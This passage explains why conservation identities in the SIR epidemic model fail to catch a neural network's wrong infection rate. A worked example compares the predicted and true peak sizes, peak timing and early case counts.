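The argument against relying on identities is that they leave too much undecided. The standard three-compartment epidemic model is

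dS/dt = −βSI/N,  dI/dt = βSI/N − γI,  dR/dt = γI

where S, I and R are the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, N is their total, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and γ is the rate of recovery. The three right-hand sides add up to zero, so the total stays constant whatever the values of β and γ.

If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the largest share of people infected at the same time is about

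1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀, where R₀ = β/γ

Suppose the epidemic starts with 10 infected people, and the true rates are β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day. A network has learned to predict the epidemic as if β were 0.2.

| | True epidemic | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 3 | 2 |
| Most people infected at once | about 30,000 | about 15,300 |
| Day of the peak | about 50 | about 91 |
| Total population throughout | 100,000 | 100,000 |

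A hospital that relied on this prediction would prepare for half the patients it would receive and expect them almost six weeks too late. Yet the prediction contains no negative numbers, the susceptible group never grows and the recovered group never shrinks. Dividing the town into ten age groups would give ten totals to check, but also 30 numbers to predict.

The residual would reveal the mistake if the tester knew β, but β depends on how people behave, and it falls when they stay at home. Using last year's value would mean relying on the kind of regularity that Lucas warned about. Case counts would be more useful, because by day 20 about 540 people would be infected in the true epidemic, compared with 74 in the network's prediction.
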